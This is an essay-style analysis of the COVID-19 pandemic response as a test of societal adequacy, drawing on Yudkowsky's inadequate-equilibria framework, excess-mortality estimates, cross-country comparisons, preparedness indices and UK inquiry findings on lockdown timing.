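# The COVID-19 pandemic response as a test of civilizational adequacy

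## What it means to test a society's adequacy

The COVID-19 pandemic began as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* estimates that there were about 22 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023 (deaths from all causes above the number expected without a pandemic). Governments shut schools and ordered people to stay at home. Scientists had vaccines ready within a year. Official inquiries are still examining who should have done what, and when.

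Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence took an early interest in the pandemic response because how a society handles a well-understood danger may indicate how it would handle a less understood one. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote that experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years. Western governments then had at least a month to watch the virus spread in China, she noted, yet most of them neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. If they skipped cheap precautions against a tangible danger, she saw little reason to hope for better with AI.

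In that debate, alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A slow takeoff is a path to very powerful AI that takes years and visibly affects the economy along the way. The researcher Paul Christiano defines it as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a June 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a less gloomy conclusion than Krakovna did. ("X-risks" are existential risks, threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.) It accepts that governments planned badly, but it also reviews predictions from that February and March and finds that many pessimists had underrated how hard governments and ordinary people would react once the danger was close. The same few months can therefore support hope or despair, and much depends on the criteria used to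 judge the response.

### Efficiency, exploitability and adequacy

The idea of adequacy comes from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He starts from the economist's notion of an efficient market and asks how far it applies beyond markets.

A price is *efficient*, relative to you, if you cannot predict which way it will move on average. Microsoft's share price may swing a lot, but it is efficient relative to you because professionals with more money and bigger computers also know anything you know about Microsoft and have already traded on it.

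A price can be inefficient without being *exploitable*. His example is a boom town where 20,000 over-optimistic buyers compete for 10,000 houses. You may be right that prices will fall and still be unable to profit, because you cannot short-sell a house (borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later for less). Since nobody can exploit the error, it persists.

*Adequacy* is the degree to which a society already takes the cheap, known actions that would reduce a harm it cares about. Yudkowsky's example is winter depression. The standard treatment is half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, and some patients do not respond to it. Yudkowsky wondered whether they would respond to far more light, looked for a study, and found none. He then hung over a hundred LED bulbs around his apartment for his wife, who he says mostly recovered. One patient is weak evidence for a treatment, and he admits that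 someone may have run the study. He is more interested in whether he should have taken the absence of a study as evidence that the idea was bad. That reasoning works in the stock market, but in medicine it works only if researchers can be relied on to try cheap, promising ideas, and he thinks they can't.

Adequacy in this sense is always relative to a task and a price. Yudkowsky speaks of part of a society being adequate "at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000", which leaves open whether it is adequate at anything else.

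An *inadequate equilibrium* is a stable situation in which a known improvement isn't made because nobody who could make it would gain by doing so. Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups, though he admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary.

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that one reason societies leave problems unfixed is that the people who decide do not gain from deciding well. His example is the Bank of Japan, which he says created too little money for years, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. Its governors would have earned no bonus for fixing this, and nobody else had the authority to.

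Another reason a society can fall short is that people who know something cannot pass it on credibly. The textbook case is a used car. The seller knows it runs well, but would say so either way, so the buyer learns nothing from hearing it. Yudkowsky's example is an intravenous formula, with fat from soybean oil, that hospitals gave some newborns for decades. He cites a trial of babies whose livers the formula had already damaged. Of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil, 18 died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 who switched to fish oil. Doctors who knew this could raise the alarm, but so many people raise alarms that listeners cannot easily tell which are true.

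The remaining cause is that nobody can improve matters by acting alone. Someone could build a better site for classified ads than Craigslist, but sellers go where the buyers are and buyers go where the sellers are, so the first person to switch finds an empty site. Research funding can have the same problem. If scientists seek citations and funders seek prestige, nobody will take on a project that would save many lives but bring neither. One altruistic scientist wouldn't change this, because that scientist would still need an altruistic funder.

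This toolkit is too easy to use. Almost any institution contains somebody with poor incentives, so a critic who wants a reason to call it inadequate can usually find one. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, Yudkowsky concedes that no rule of reasoning will stop a determined person from misusing it. Another objection, which he calls modesty, is that if the experts are not doing something you think is obvious, the most likely explanation is that you have missed something. In an old joke, an economist reasons this way when he walks past a $20 bill on the pavement because, if it were real, somebody would have picked it up. Yudkowsky replies in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter, that whether this reasoning holds depends on whether anyone who could pick up the bill would get to keep it.

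His evidence on Japan leaves room for doubt, though. The Bank changed course under new leadership in 2013, and he reports that the economy then went from shrinking to growing by 2.3%. This only compares one country before and after the change, and many other things could have changed in the same months.

### What a fair test needs

Showing that a society is inadequate takes more than a bad outcome and a plausible story about incentives. Four requirements matter most.

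A test of adequacy starts with the *ex ante standard*, which means judging a decision by what could be known when it was made, not by how things turned out. People find this hard. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students rated other people's medical decisions and gambles. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decider had, so the outcome should not have affected their view of the thinking behind the choice, but it did. The first of those experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692. Under the same standard, a reckless choice that happened to turn out well earns no credit.

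Some criticism of the pandemic response is easy to justify. Christina Pagel's *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare* collects testimony about Britain's second wave, in the autumn of 2020, from scientists who had advised the government. One of them, Professor Edmunds, told the inquiry, "We let this second wave happen," and said the failure was not due to a lack of knowledge.

The next requirement is a better option that people knew about at the time. It must be a specific action rather than a goal such as stopping the virus. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, gives an example in *Module 2 Report* (2025). She finds that if the restrictions announced on 16 March 2020 had come earlier, the stay-at-home lockdown a week later might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary.

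The test should also compare the society with one that took the option it passed up. If the option worked there, that is the best answer to the doubt that it was ever a real one. Hallett could compare four governments that faced the same emergency, those of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In the autumn of 2020, Scotland responded to outbreaks with swift, strict local measures. Its cases grew more slowly, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. Scotland differs from England in other ways, so the comparison reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it.

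Last, somebody has to estimate how much harm the mistakes did, because every large organization makes mistakes and most of them are small. Hallett estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48% of deaths in the first wave. Any such number depends on a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened under a different decision, which no one can observe. The estimate also has to subtract the harms of locking down from the benefits. Hallett credits the lockdowns with saving lives, but also says that they delayed diagnoses, deepened inequality and brought ordinary childhood to a halt.

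### Why the pandemic is a candidate

Few disasters meet these requirements as well as COVID-19. Experts had forecast something like it, and it had precedents, including SARS, a related coronavirus that spread between countries in 2003. WHO (2020) counts the emergency it declared in January 2020 as its sixth under the current international health rules. COVID-19 also reached almost every country within a few months, so for nearly any decision, someone elsewhere chose differently.

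The pandemic tested governments repeatedly, so we can judge whether they learned as well as whether they had prepared. Governments that acted late in March 2020 had another chance in September, and another when more contagious variants appeared. Hallett calls the repeated failures of late 2020 inexcusable, though she finds that the four governments planned their exit from the 2021 lockdown better.

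I would not lean too hard on "well-understood", however.

This kind of danger was familiar, but its details were new. WHO (2020), in its log of the response, records that on 14 January it was still relaying Chinese findings of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people. It did not report evidence that people could infect others before showing symptoms until 2 April. Krakovna notes that this presymptomatic spread was one of the ways in which the lessons of SARS failed to carry over. A fair judge would excuse more mistakes in January than in March, and very few by the following autumn.

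### How an epidemic grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, 100 infected people infect 300, who infect 900, and the *n*th round of infections contains 100 × 3ⁿ people. The fifth round contains 24,300. If R is 0.7, the fifth round contains about 17. This kind of change is exponential, meaning that each round multiplies the number by a constant factor. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* put R at 3 to 4 when nobody took precautions, 0.6 to 0.8 under European lockdowns and 0.4 in Wuhan. These were a blogger's figures from mid-2020, but they give the right sense of scale.

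When cases grow exponentially, even a short delay lets an outbreak grow much larger. By WHO's count, confirmed cases passed 100,000 on 7 March 2020 and a million on 4 April, doubling about every eight and a half days. At that pace, a government that waits one week faces nearly 80% more cases. Confirmed cases also depend on how many people get tested, so the true rate could have been higher or lower. Acting early is difficult largely because the numbers still look harmless.

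R also depends on behavior. People stay home when cases rise and go out again when cases fall, and the LessWrong post suggests that this is why R hovered so close to 1 in the United States. Even without a lockdown, life would not have been ordinary, because frightened people would have stayed home anyway.

The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people who die. It is usually lower than deaths divided by confirmed cases, because mild infections often go unrecorded. In the UK governments' reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. With an illustrative fatality rate of 1%, that would mean roughly 540,000 deaths in a country of 67 million. The rate can rise if hospitals fill up and patients who would have survived with treatment go without it.

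### From the first report to the end of the emergency

Most of the international dates below come from WHO's logs, which are reliable for dates but are also one participant's account of its own conduct. The British dates come from Hallett. The sources for the end of the emergency are the committee report (WHO, 2023) and the press conference at which WHO announced the decision (WHO, 2023).

| Date | Event |
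|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's office in China picks up a notice from Wuhan about cases of viral pneumonia. |
| 11–12 January 2020 | China shares the genetic sequence of the virus. |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China. |
| 23 January | WHO's emergency committee splits evenly on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. |
| 30 January | WHO declares one, with fewer than 100 reported cases and no reported deaths outside China. |
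| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic and complains of "alarming levels of inaction". |
| 23 March | The UK goes into its first lockdown. |
| 4 April | Confirmed cases worldwide pass one million. |
| Autumn 2020 | A second wave hits the UK, and the more contagious Alpha variant emerges in Kent. |
| December 2020 | The UK becomes the first country to begin a vaccination program. |
| 24 February 2021 | Ghana receives the first doses shipped outside India by COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines. |
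| Late 2021 | The Omicron variant, more contagious again, drives a new rise in infections. |
| May 2022 | The UK lifts its last restrictions. |
| 5 May 2023 | WHO announces the end of the emergency, 1,221 days after the first report and 13.3 billion vaccine doses later. |

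## Scoring national responses

Most researchers compare national responses by excess deaths because official COVID-19 death counts aren't comparable between countries. A country that tests few people records few COVID-19 deaths. Egypt, for example, had about 12 excess deaths for every COVID-19 death it reported.

### How researchers estimate excess deaths

If researchers expected 100 deaths in a month and 140 people died, the excess is 40, and the P-score (the excess as a percentage of expected deaths) is 40%. The 140 deaths were counted, but the 100 is an estimate of how many people would have died without the pandemic, and many of the disagreements start with that estimate.

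Germany's excess death estimates show how much the baseline matters. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, first put German excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 195,000. They had raised the counts for 2016 to 2018 to allow for deaths that might have gone unregistered, which made 2019 look unusually low. The flexible curve they fitted followed this dip downwards and so predicted too few deaths for 2020 and 2021. When they returned to the original counts and used a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000.

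In an ageing population, more people die each year even if the risk at any given age stays the same, so a baseline that ignores ageing counts some ordinary deaths as excess. *Mortality in Frankfurt am Main, Germany, 2020–2023* cites two calculations for Germany over the same two years, which found 128,557 excess deaths without age adjustment and 54,740 with it.

The biggest difficulty is that many countries lack complete death records. The WHO team had monthly national totals for only 100 of 194 member states, including 6 of the 47 in WHO's Africa region. For countries with no usable records, they estimated deaths using data such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that came back positive, and national income. For India, they scaled up data from 17 of 36 states and territories to get an estimate of 4.74 million excess deaths (range 3.31 to 6.45 million).

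Their global total for 2020 and 2021 is 14.83 million (13.23 to 16.58 million). *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) estimates 18.2 million (17.1 to 19.6 million) for the same period. Wang and colleagues, working with the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, combined six baseline models, giving more weight to those that best predicted deaths not used to fit them, and left out weeks with heat-wave deaths in western Europe. They also report the total from *The Economist*'s model, 18.0 million (12.9 to 21.0 million).

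All three totals are about three times the official count. But the WHO and IHME ranges do not overlap, so at least one of them is probably too narrow. IHME's figure for India is lower than WHO's, so India doesn't explain the gap. *The Economist*'s much wider range includes both other totals and is probably the fairest picture of what anyone can know about places without death registers.

Country rankings hold up better than death totals, at least among countries with good records. Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2022), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, tried every possible baseline period for 33 countries. The estimates changed a lot, but the order of the countries hardly did. Msemburi and colleagues still warn against reading a ranking as grades for governments, because age, crowding, customs and the timing of new variants also affect how many people die.

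### Nine countries compared

The table gives excess deaths per 100,000 people. The yearly rates come from Wang and colleagues, except Taiwan's, which is calculated from Think Global Health's estimate that 2,700 fewer people died there than expected over the two years. The totals for longer periods come from *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which projected expected deaths for each age group and sex from the trend between 2015 and 2019. It covers 34 countries, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Peru.

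| Country | Per year, 2020–21 | Total, 2020–22 | Total, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −6 | – | – |
| South Korea | 4 | – | – |
| New Zealand | −9 | −21 | −35 |
| Australia | −38 | 81 | 158 |
| Sweden | 91 | 131 | 169 |
| Germany | 121 | 212 | 261 |
| UK | 127 | 268 (England and Wales) | 366 (England and Wales) |
| US | 179 | 405 | 431 |
| Peru | 529 | – | – |

A negative number means that fewer people died than expected. This happened partly because measures against COVID-19 also stopped influenza. The WHO team estimated that almost twice as many people died in Peru as in normal times. Some writers on AI risk have taken the gap between places like Taiwan and the US as a sign that a bad response is not inevitable.

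Australia's death rate had been falling by about 2% a year before the pandemic. Chen and colleagues assume that it would have kept falling, so their baseline for 2024 is about 10% below the 2019 level. Some of Australia's later excess deaths may therefore appear only because the death rate didn't fall as assumed, which might have happened even without a pandemic.

From 2020 to 2022 the US, with about 333 million people, had 193 more excess deaths per 100,000 people than Germany. If the US had matched Germany's rate, about 640,000 fewer people would have died. At Australia's rate, about 1.1 million fewer would have died.

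The choice of estimate matters here as well. For 2020 and 2021 alone, the German comparison gives about 690,000 deaths using Chen and colleagues' rates, 440,000 using WHO's totals and 370,000 using IHME's. The three teams roughly agree on US excess deaths, at between 0.9 and 1.1 million, but their estimates for Germany range from about 80,000 to 203,000.

American governments could not have saved all 370,000 of those people by acting differently in 2020. Americans were already heavier than Germans, many had no health insurance, and drug overdose deaths, which also count as excess deaths, rose sharply during the pandemic. However, Germany has the older population, which should have made its task harder.

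Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in deaths below the normal trend after the pandemic in only three of their 34 countries. The drop offset 10% of the earlier excess in Greece and 21% in Latvia and Poland. If many of the victims were frail and would have died soon anyway, as is often argued, deaths should have dropped below the trend once the pandemic had passed. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that the pandemic mostly brought forward deaths by a year or two. It isn't conclusive, because a baseline that overestimates how much mortality would have improved could hide a drop.

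### Preparedness scores and trust

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The US ranked first, the UK second and New Zealand 35th.

The fullest test of whether such scores predicted anything was *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, by Bollyky, Hulland and the other COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022). It compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It treated the infection rate and the share of infected people who died as separate outcomes, since a country can be good at preventing infection and bad at treating it. The study adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income and crowding, and fatality rates for age, body weight,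 smoking and other risks. It then compared the remaining differences between countries with 28 indicators, one at a time.

The index, WHO's own preparedness evaluations, and measures of health-care capacity had no meaningful association with infections or fatality. Trust was associated with infections but not with fatality. The share of people who say that most people can be trusted explained 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in government explained 7.4%. About 61% remained unexplained after accounting for trust and the background factors.

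The study's best-known estimate is that there would have been about 40% fewer infections worldwide if trust between people had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark. The equivalent figure for trust in government is 13%. Both estimates assume that trust causes lower infection rates.

There are good reasons to doubt that trust itself lowered infections. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to be more unequal and more corrupt, and testing one indicator at a time cannot separate these factors. It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. In phone data, larger drops in movement were associated with low corruption rather than with trust, which weakens the explanation that trusting people follow advice and stay home. Trust was associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries, but this can't fully explain the link between trust and infections,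 which was already present in the first ten months, before vaccines were available.

Several researchers have defended the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with COVID-19 death rates in the UK and major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52), but the correlation had vanished by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (−0.55). Assessments of the index made in the summer of 2020 partly reflected where the virus had arrived first.

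Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the apparent failure to misclassified deaths and to the older populations and earlier outbreaks of high-scoring countries. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* links better preparedness to more complete data, so comparing official death counts makes countries that record deaths properly look worse.

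This defence works better against the early studies than against Bollyky and colleagues, who had already adjusted for age and for unreported deaths. The most recent evidence also limits what the index can show. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries using the index's 2021 edition. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But rich countries have higher scores, and the association mostly disappeared among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone.

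So the index may distinguish rich countries from poor ones but be little help in predicting which rich countries will do well. It mostly records what a country has, such as laboratories and plans, while adequacy also depends on whether anyone uses them in time.

### When schooling, output and liberty count

A ranking by deaths leaves out what people gave up to prevent them. Sweden kept schools open for children under 16, while Peru kept most classrooms shut for about two years. People in Melbourne spent 262 days in lockdown, and for much of the pandemic Australians needed permission to leave their own country. In 2020 national output fell by about a tenth in the UK and Peru and by roughly 2 to 4% in the US, Sweden, Australia and Germany, while Taiwan's grew by about 3%.

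Some countries rank the same however these factors are weighted. Taiwan and South Korea had almost no excess deaths in the first two years and never ordered their whole populations to stay at home, though both used phone data to trace or monitor people, which somewhat reduced privacy. Peru locked down early and strictly, and did badly on deaths, schooling and output. Sweden had fewer excess deaths than Germany, the UK or the US, with lighter rules than any of them had at their strictest.

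Australia's place is much less secure. A composite score combines several outcomes into one number, so its builder must decide how much each outcome is worth. From 2020 to 2022, Sweden had 50 more excess deaths per 100,000 people than Australia. Preventing those deaths would be worth $500 per resident if preventing one death is worth $1 million, or $2,500 if it is worth $5 million. If the burden of Australia's restrictions exceeded that of Sweden's by more than the resulting amount per resident, Sweden did better.

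Counting deaths through 2024 reduces the gap between the two countries to 11 per 100,000, worth between $110 and $550 per resident. Their margins of error overlap by then, so there may be no gap at all. Many people in Melbourne would put the cost of their lockdowns far above $550, though someone in Perth, who lived almost normally for most of 2020 and 2021, might not.

The same calculation gives a clearer answer for the US. It had 324 more excess deaths per 100,000 people than Australia from 2020 to 2022, a loss of $3,240 per resident at the lower price and $16,200 at the higher one. Americans also lived with long school closures and months of restrictions, so it is hard to find a set of weights that puts the US ahead.

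This calculation leaves out a lot, including lasting illness and whatever effect lost schooling will have on children's later lives. Including them would mean putting a price on each, and people who disagreed about lockdowns in 2020 would disagree about those prices too.

### Sweden and China

Both sides of the argument about restrictions can cite Sweden because they count deaths up to different dates. In 2020 Sweden had 73 excess deaths per 100,000 people, while Norway had 9 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected. At Norway's rate, about 8,500 fewer Swedes would have died that year. In 2022 the order reversed, with 77 excess deaths per 100,000 in Norway and 40 in Sweden. From 2020 to 2024, Sweden's total of 169 per 100,000 was close to Norway's 152 and well below Finland's 259. Denmark had the lowest total of the four, at −21.

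Sweden's record looks better over the longer term, but the deaths in spring 2020 still count against it. Those people lost years of life, and deaths in a neighboring country two years later do not make up for that loss. But nobody knew in March 2020 that vaccines would arrive within a year. Postponing infections is most valuable if a vaccine is coming, so Sweden's strategy was more reasonable given what was known at the time than it looks now. It would have been more reasonable still if the country had protected its care homes.

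China made the opposite choice, suppressing the virus, but ended that policy badly. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 1,000 people in China had caught the virus by September 2021, compared with 433 in 1,000 worldwide. The government kept suppressing outbreaks with mass testing and citywide lockdowns until December 2022. Then, after public protests and with the Omicron variant already spreading, it dropped most of its controls within weeks, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster.

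Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people died. One estimate, extrapolated from deaths among members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is 917,000 excess deaths in Chinese cities in two months. Elderly academicians are a small and unusual group, so the true figure could be quite different. If the estimate is roughly right, there were about 100 excess deaths per 100,000 city dwellers, still far below the cumulative American rate.

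New Zealand is a fairer comparison for China's reopening than the US is. It also kept the virus out, but it vaccinated most adults before reopening in stages. It had 40 excess deaths per 100,000 in 2022, but fewer deaths than expected over the three years combined. China had the same two years to vaccinate its oldest people, and its decision to reopen in midwinter with so many of them unprotected was a foreseeable failure.

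### Did officials oversell the restrictions?

The most prominent academic case against the restrictions is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. They argue that before 2020, pandemic planners doubted the value of measures such as closing businesses and schools and warned about the costs, but that governments adopted those measures anyway and spoke as if the science were settled. Comparing US states, they find that until vaccines arrived, states with Democratic governors had no clear advantage in COVID-19 deaths, although they generally kept restrictions for longer. Macedo and Lee also say that officials and scientists treated critics as dangerous when they should have answered them.

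Critics of the book reply that US states were not a controlled experiment. The virus reached New York before anyone there had taken precautions, and states often tightened their rules because an outbreak was already bad, which makes strict rules look useless. State borders were open, and frightened people stayed home whatever their governor had ordered. The old plans were mostly about influenza and were written before Australia and New Zealand held a virus off until a vaccine was ready.

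These replies make a strong case that restrictions could save lives. They are a weaker answer to the charge that officials rarely set out the costs or admitted how little they knew, because a measure can be worth taking even when its advocates overstate the evidence for it.

The studies of national death rates don't settle the argument either. Bollyky and colleagues describe mask mandates and distancing rules as important, but their analysis tested neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that protecting only the most vulnerable was not enough, which would count against the main alternative to lockdowns. But although they had data on deaths by age, they had none on which countries had tried that approach.

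Official reviewers in Sweden and New Zealand have weighed controlling the virus against preserving personal freedom. Sweden's Corona Commission, in its final report of February 2022, endorsed the decision to rely mainly on advice, which had left people freer than elsewhere, but found that the country should have acted sooner and more forcefully in February and March 2020. New Zealand's Royal Commission concluded in 2024 that eliminating the virus had been the right strategy, but that some vaccine mandates covered too many people and lasted too long.

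The New Zealand and Swedish commissions each approved of their own country's basic approach, even though the approaches were close to opposites. One explanation is that what works depends on the country, since New Zealand is a remote island nation and Sweden is not. Another is that national reviewers tend to forgive their country's choice and criticize how officials carried it out.

Australia's inquiry, also published in 2024, gave the government credit for closing the border and acting early. But it found that officials had often failed to explain the evidence behind their decisions, that this had reduced public trust, and that Australians were unlikely to accept many of the same measures again. If trust matters as much as Bollyky and colleagues suspect, the response that kept Australia's death rate low has also left the country more vulnerable to the next pandemic.

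## Warnings and delay in early 2020

British and American officials had rehearsed a pandemic in the four years before COVID-19. The rehearsals revealed many of the weaknesses that cost lives in 2020, but the two governments had fixed only some of them.

### Three rehearsals

Britain's largest rehearsal was Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016. The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) describes it as a three-day test of the country's plans for a serious influenza pandemic, with more than 950 participants. The scenario involved up to 400,000 excess deaths. Public Health England, which wrote up the results, concluded that Britain's preparations were "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic (quoted by Peters in *Lloyd*).

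Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into care homes. Local officials at Exercise Cygnus doubted the homes could cope, according to East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020). In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged patients, some of them untested, to care homes. By that August, care home residents accounted for over a quarter of England's COVID-19 deaths.

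Ministers and the care sector disagreed about whether officials had carried out the 22 recommendations. In a June 2020 debate recorded on Parallel Parliament (2020), the health minister Lord Bethell said that officials had completed them by spring 2018. A fellow peer quoted the head of Care England, who said that clear recommendations "haven't been implemented". An internal paper from later that month, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), shows that at least one recommendation was unfinished, because officials still had to write a document explaining how the whole response would fit together. The exercise had also led officials to draft an influenza bill, which a government statement on Parallel Parliament (2020) credits with speeding up the Coronavirus Act.

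The same statement admits that Cygnus was not designed to look for ways to prevent widespread transmission. Even if officials had carried out every recommendation, they would mostly have been better prepared to care for the sick and bury the dead.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* finds that testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity in hospitals and care homes came up repeatedly as problems in exercises between 2003 and 2016. The repetition is more damning than a single list of failures, which any exercise meant to strain a system will produce. The report blames staff turnover, a habit of writing plans instead of building anything, and secrecy, which kept outsiders from complaining. Officials also set pandemic work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Two former ministers told the Inquiry that these preparations had helped, because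 they brought in about 15,000 extra staff and improved stocks of medicines.

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a new influenza virus arrived from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, and states could not get enough protective equipment. That October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, an exercise about a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people. The first report from Wuhan came about ten weeks later. Nobody could have rebuilt a supply chain in that time, whereas Britain's Exercise Cygnus, held in 2016, had left more than three years to prepare. The two 2019 exercises are therefore better evidence of what experts knew than of what governments neglected.

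### January to March

Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day of the first report. Britain's emergency science advisers first met on 22 January (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). The next day the Chinese government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. WHO declared an international emergency a week later, but the declaration did not force governments to do much.

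Hallett calls February "a lost month" for Britain. The country had too few tests to detect most infections, and the health department was still assuring colleagues that it was well prepared. Italy closed off a group of northern towns in late February, all of Lombardy on 8 March and the rest of the country a day later. Hospitals were filling up in one of the richest parts of Europe, which was evidence of the danger even for people who doubted the Chinese figures. On 16 March Britain advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home.

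During these weeks many people compared the virus with influenza. On 1 February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tweeted a rhyme about how Americans were at low risk from the coronavirus and high risk from flu. Newspapers ran similar pieces. On 4 February the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told a worried friend that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now, though the virus was worth watching. He reproduces this reply in *On “armchair epidemiology”* and points out that it was strictly correct. But it compared how many people each disease was killing that week, when the important difference was how fast the numbers were growing.

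Aaronson thinks he held back out of fear of looking foolish, and his readers had similar stories. One suggested cancelling a large physics conference in mid-February, and his department chair accused him of fear-mongering. Another worked out in March that 3 million Americans might die, found the figure too crazy to say aloud, and guessed 30,000 instead. Aaronson concludes that people should give more weight to the contrarians who were right. A commenter objects that he has not counted the contrarians who were wrong, and that without that count nobody can tell good judgment from luck.

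Investors had money at stake and still reacted late. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at a record high on 19 February, four weeks after Wuhan shut down, then lost about a third of its value in under five weeks. A rough calculation makes their reaction look less like a failure. If investors saw a one-in-twenty chance of such a fall, shares should have dropped by less than 2%, which would have been hard to notice. If they saw a one-in-five chance, shares should have dropped by about 7%. The record high therefore suggests that investors thought a pandemic unlikely, and many governments probably agreed. But even a one-in-twenty chance of disaster justifies buying masks, so governments had less excuse for acting on that belief.

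### The arithmetic of delay

If infections double every *d* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* days. With a doubling time of three days, they grow about fivefold in a week and 25-fold in two weeks. Confirmed cases worldwide grew much more slowly in March 2020 because the total included China, where the outbreak was already under control.

Deaths are a poor guide to an epidemic growing at this speed. Suppose that 1% of infected people die, about three weeks after infection. One death then implies roughly 100 infections three weeks earlier. Infections double seven times in those three weeks, so a government that waits for the first death before acting already has about 12,800.

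### The figure of 23,000

Hallett's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They divided the population of each English region into people who could still catch the virus, those who were infected but not yet infectious, those who were infectious, and those who had recovered or died. They added care homes and hospital wards, and adjusted the model until it matched records of deaths, admissions and antibody tests. They then ran the model again with the lockdown starting a week earlier.

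In the model, 48,600 people died in the first wave. Imposing restrictions a week earlier lowered the total to 25,600, a difference of 23,000, while imposing them a week later raised it to 132,800. The estimate for the earlier date ranges from 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, so acting a week earlier could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter from February 2026, criticises Hallett's summary for saying too confidently that modelling had "established" the figure, and for describing the wrong scenario. Neil Ferguson, whose team built the model, confirmed that the team had modelled both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March as starting a week earlier. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too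 definitive, but that the finding rested on all the evidence and still stood. By then news outlets had reported the figure as fact, including the BBC in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

The second complaint matters for the ex ante standard. To save 23,000 people in the way the model describes, ministers would have had to tell the public on 9 March to avoid contact and on the 16th to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says it was clear by 13 March that Britain had several times more cases than previously thought. It was therefore reasonable to expect a lockdown on the 16th. Acting on the 9th was possible, but expecting it is a harsher test, because the British data were not yet in and ministers would have had to rely on what had happened in Lombardy.

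The most serious technical criticism of the model by Knock and colleagues is in Wood and Wit (2021), *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*. The model allowed the rate of transmission to change direction only on certain dates, mostly those of government announcements, and these did not include the school and pub closures of 20 March. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model so that the rate could change direction at any time to fit the data, and found that R probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. They conclude that the model is not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on a different date. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, had reached a similar conclusion about when R fell below 1 by working backwards from deaths to the likely dates of infection.

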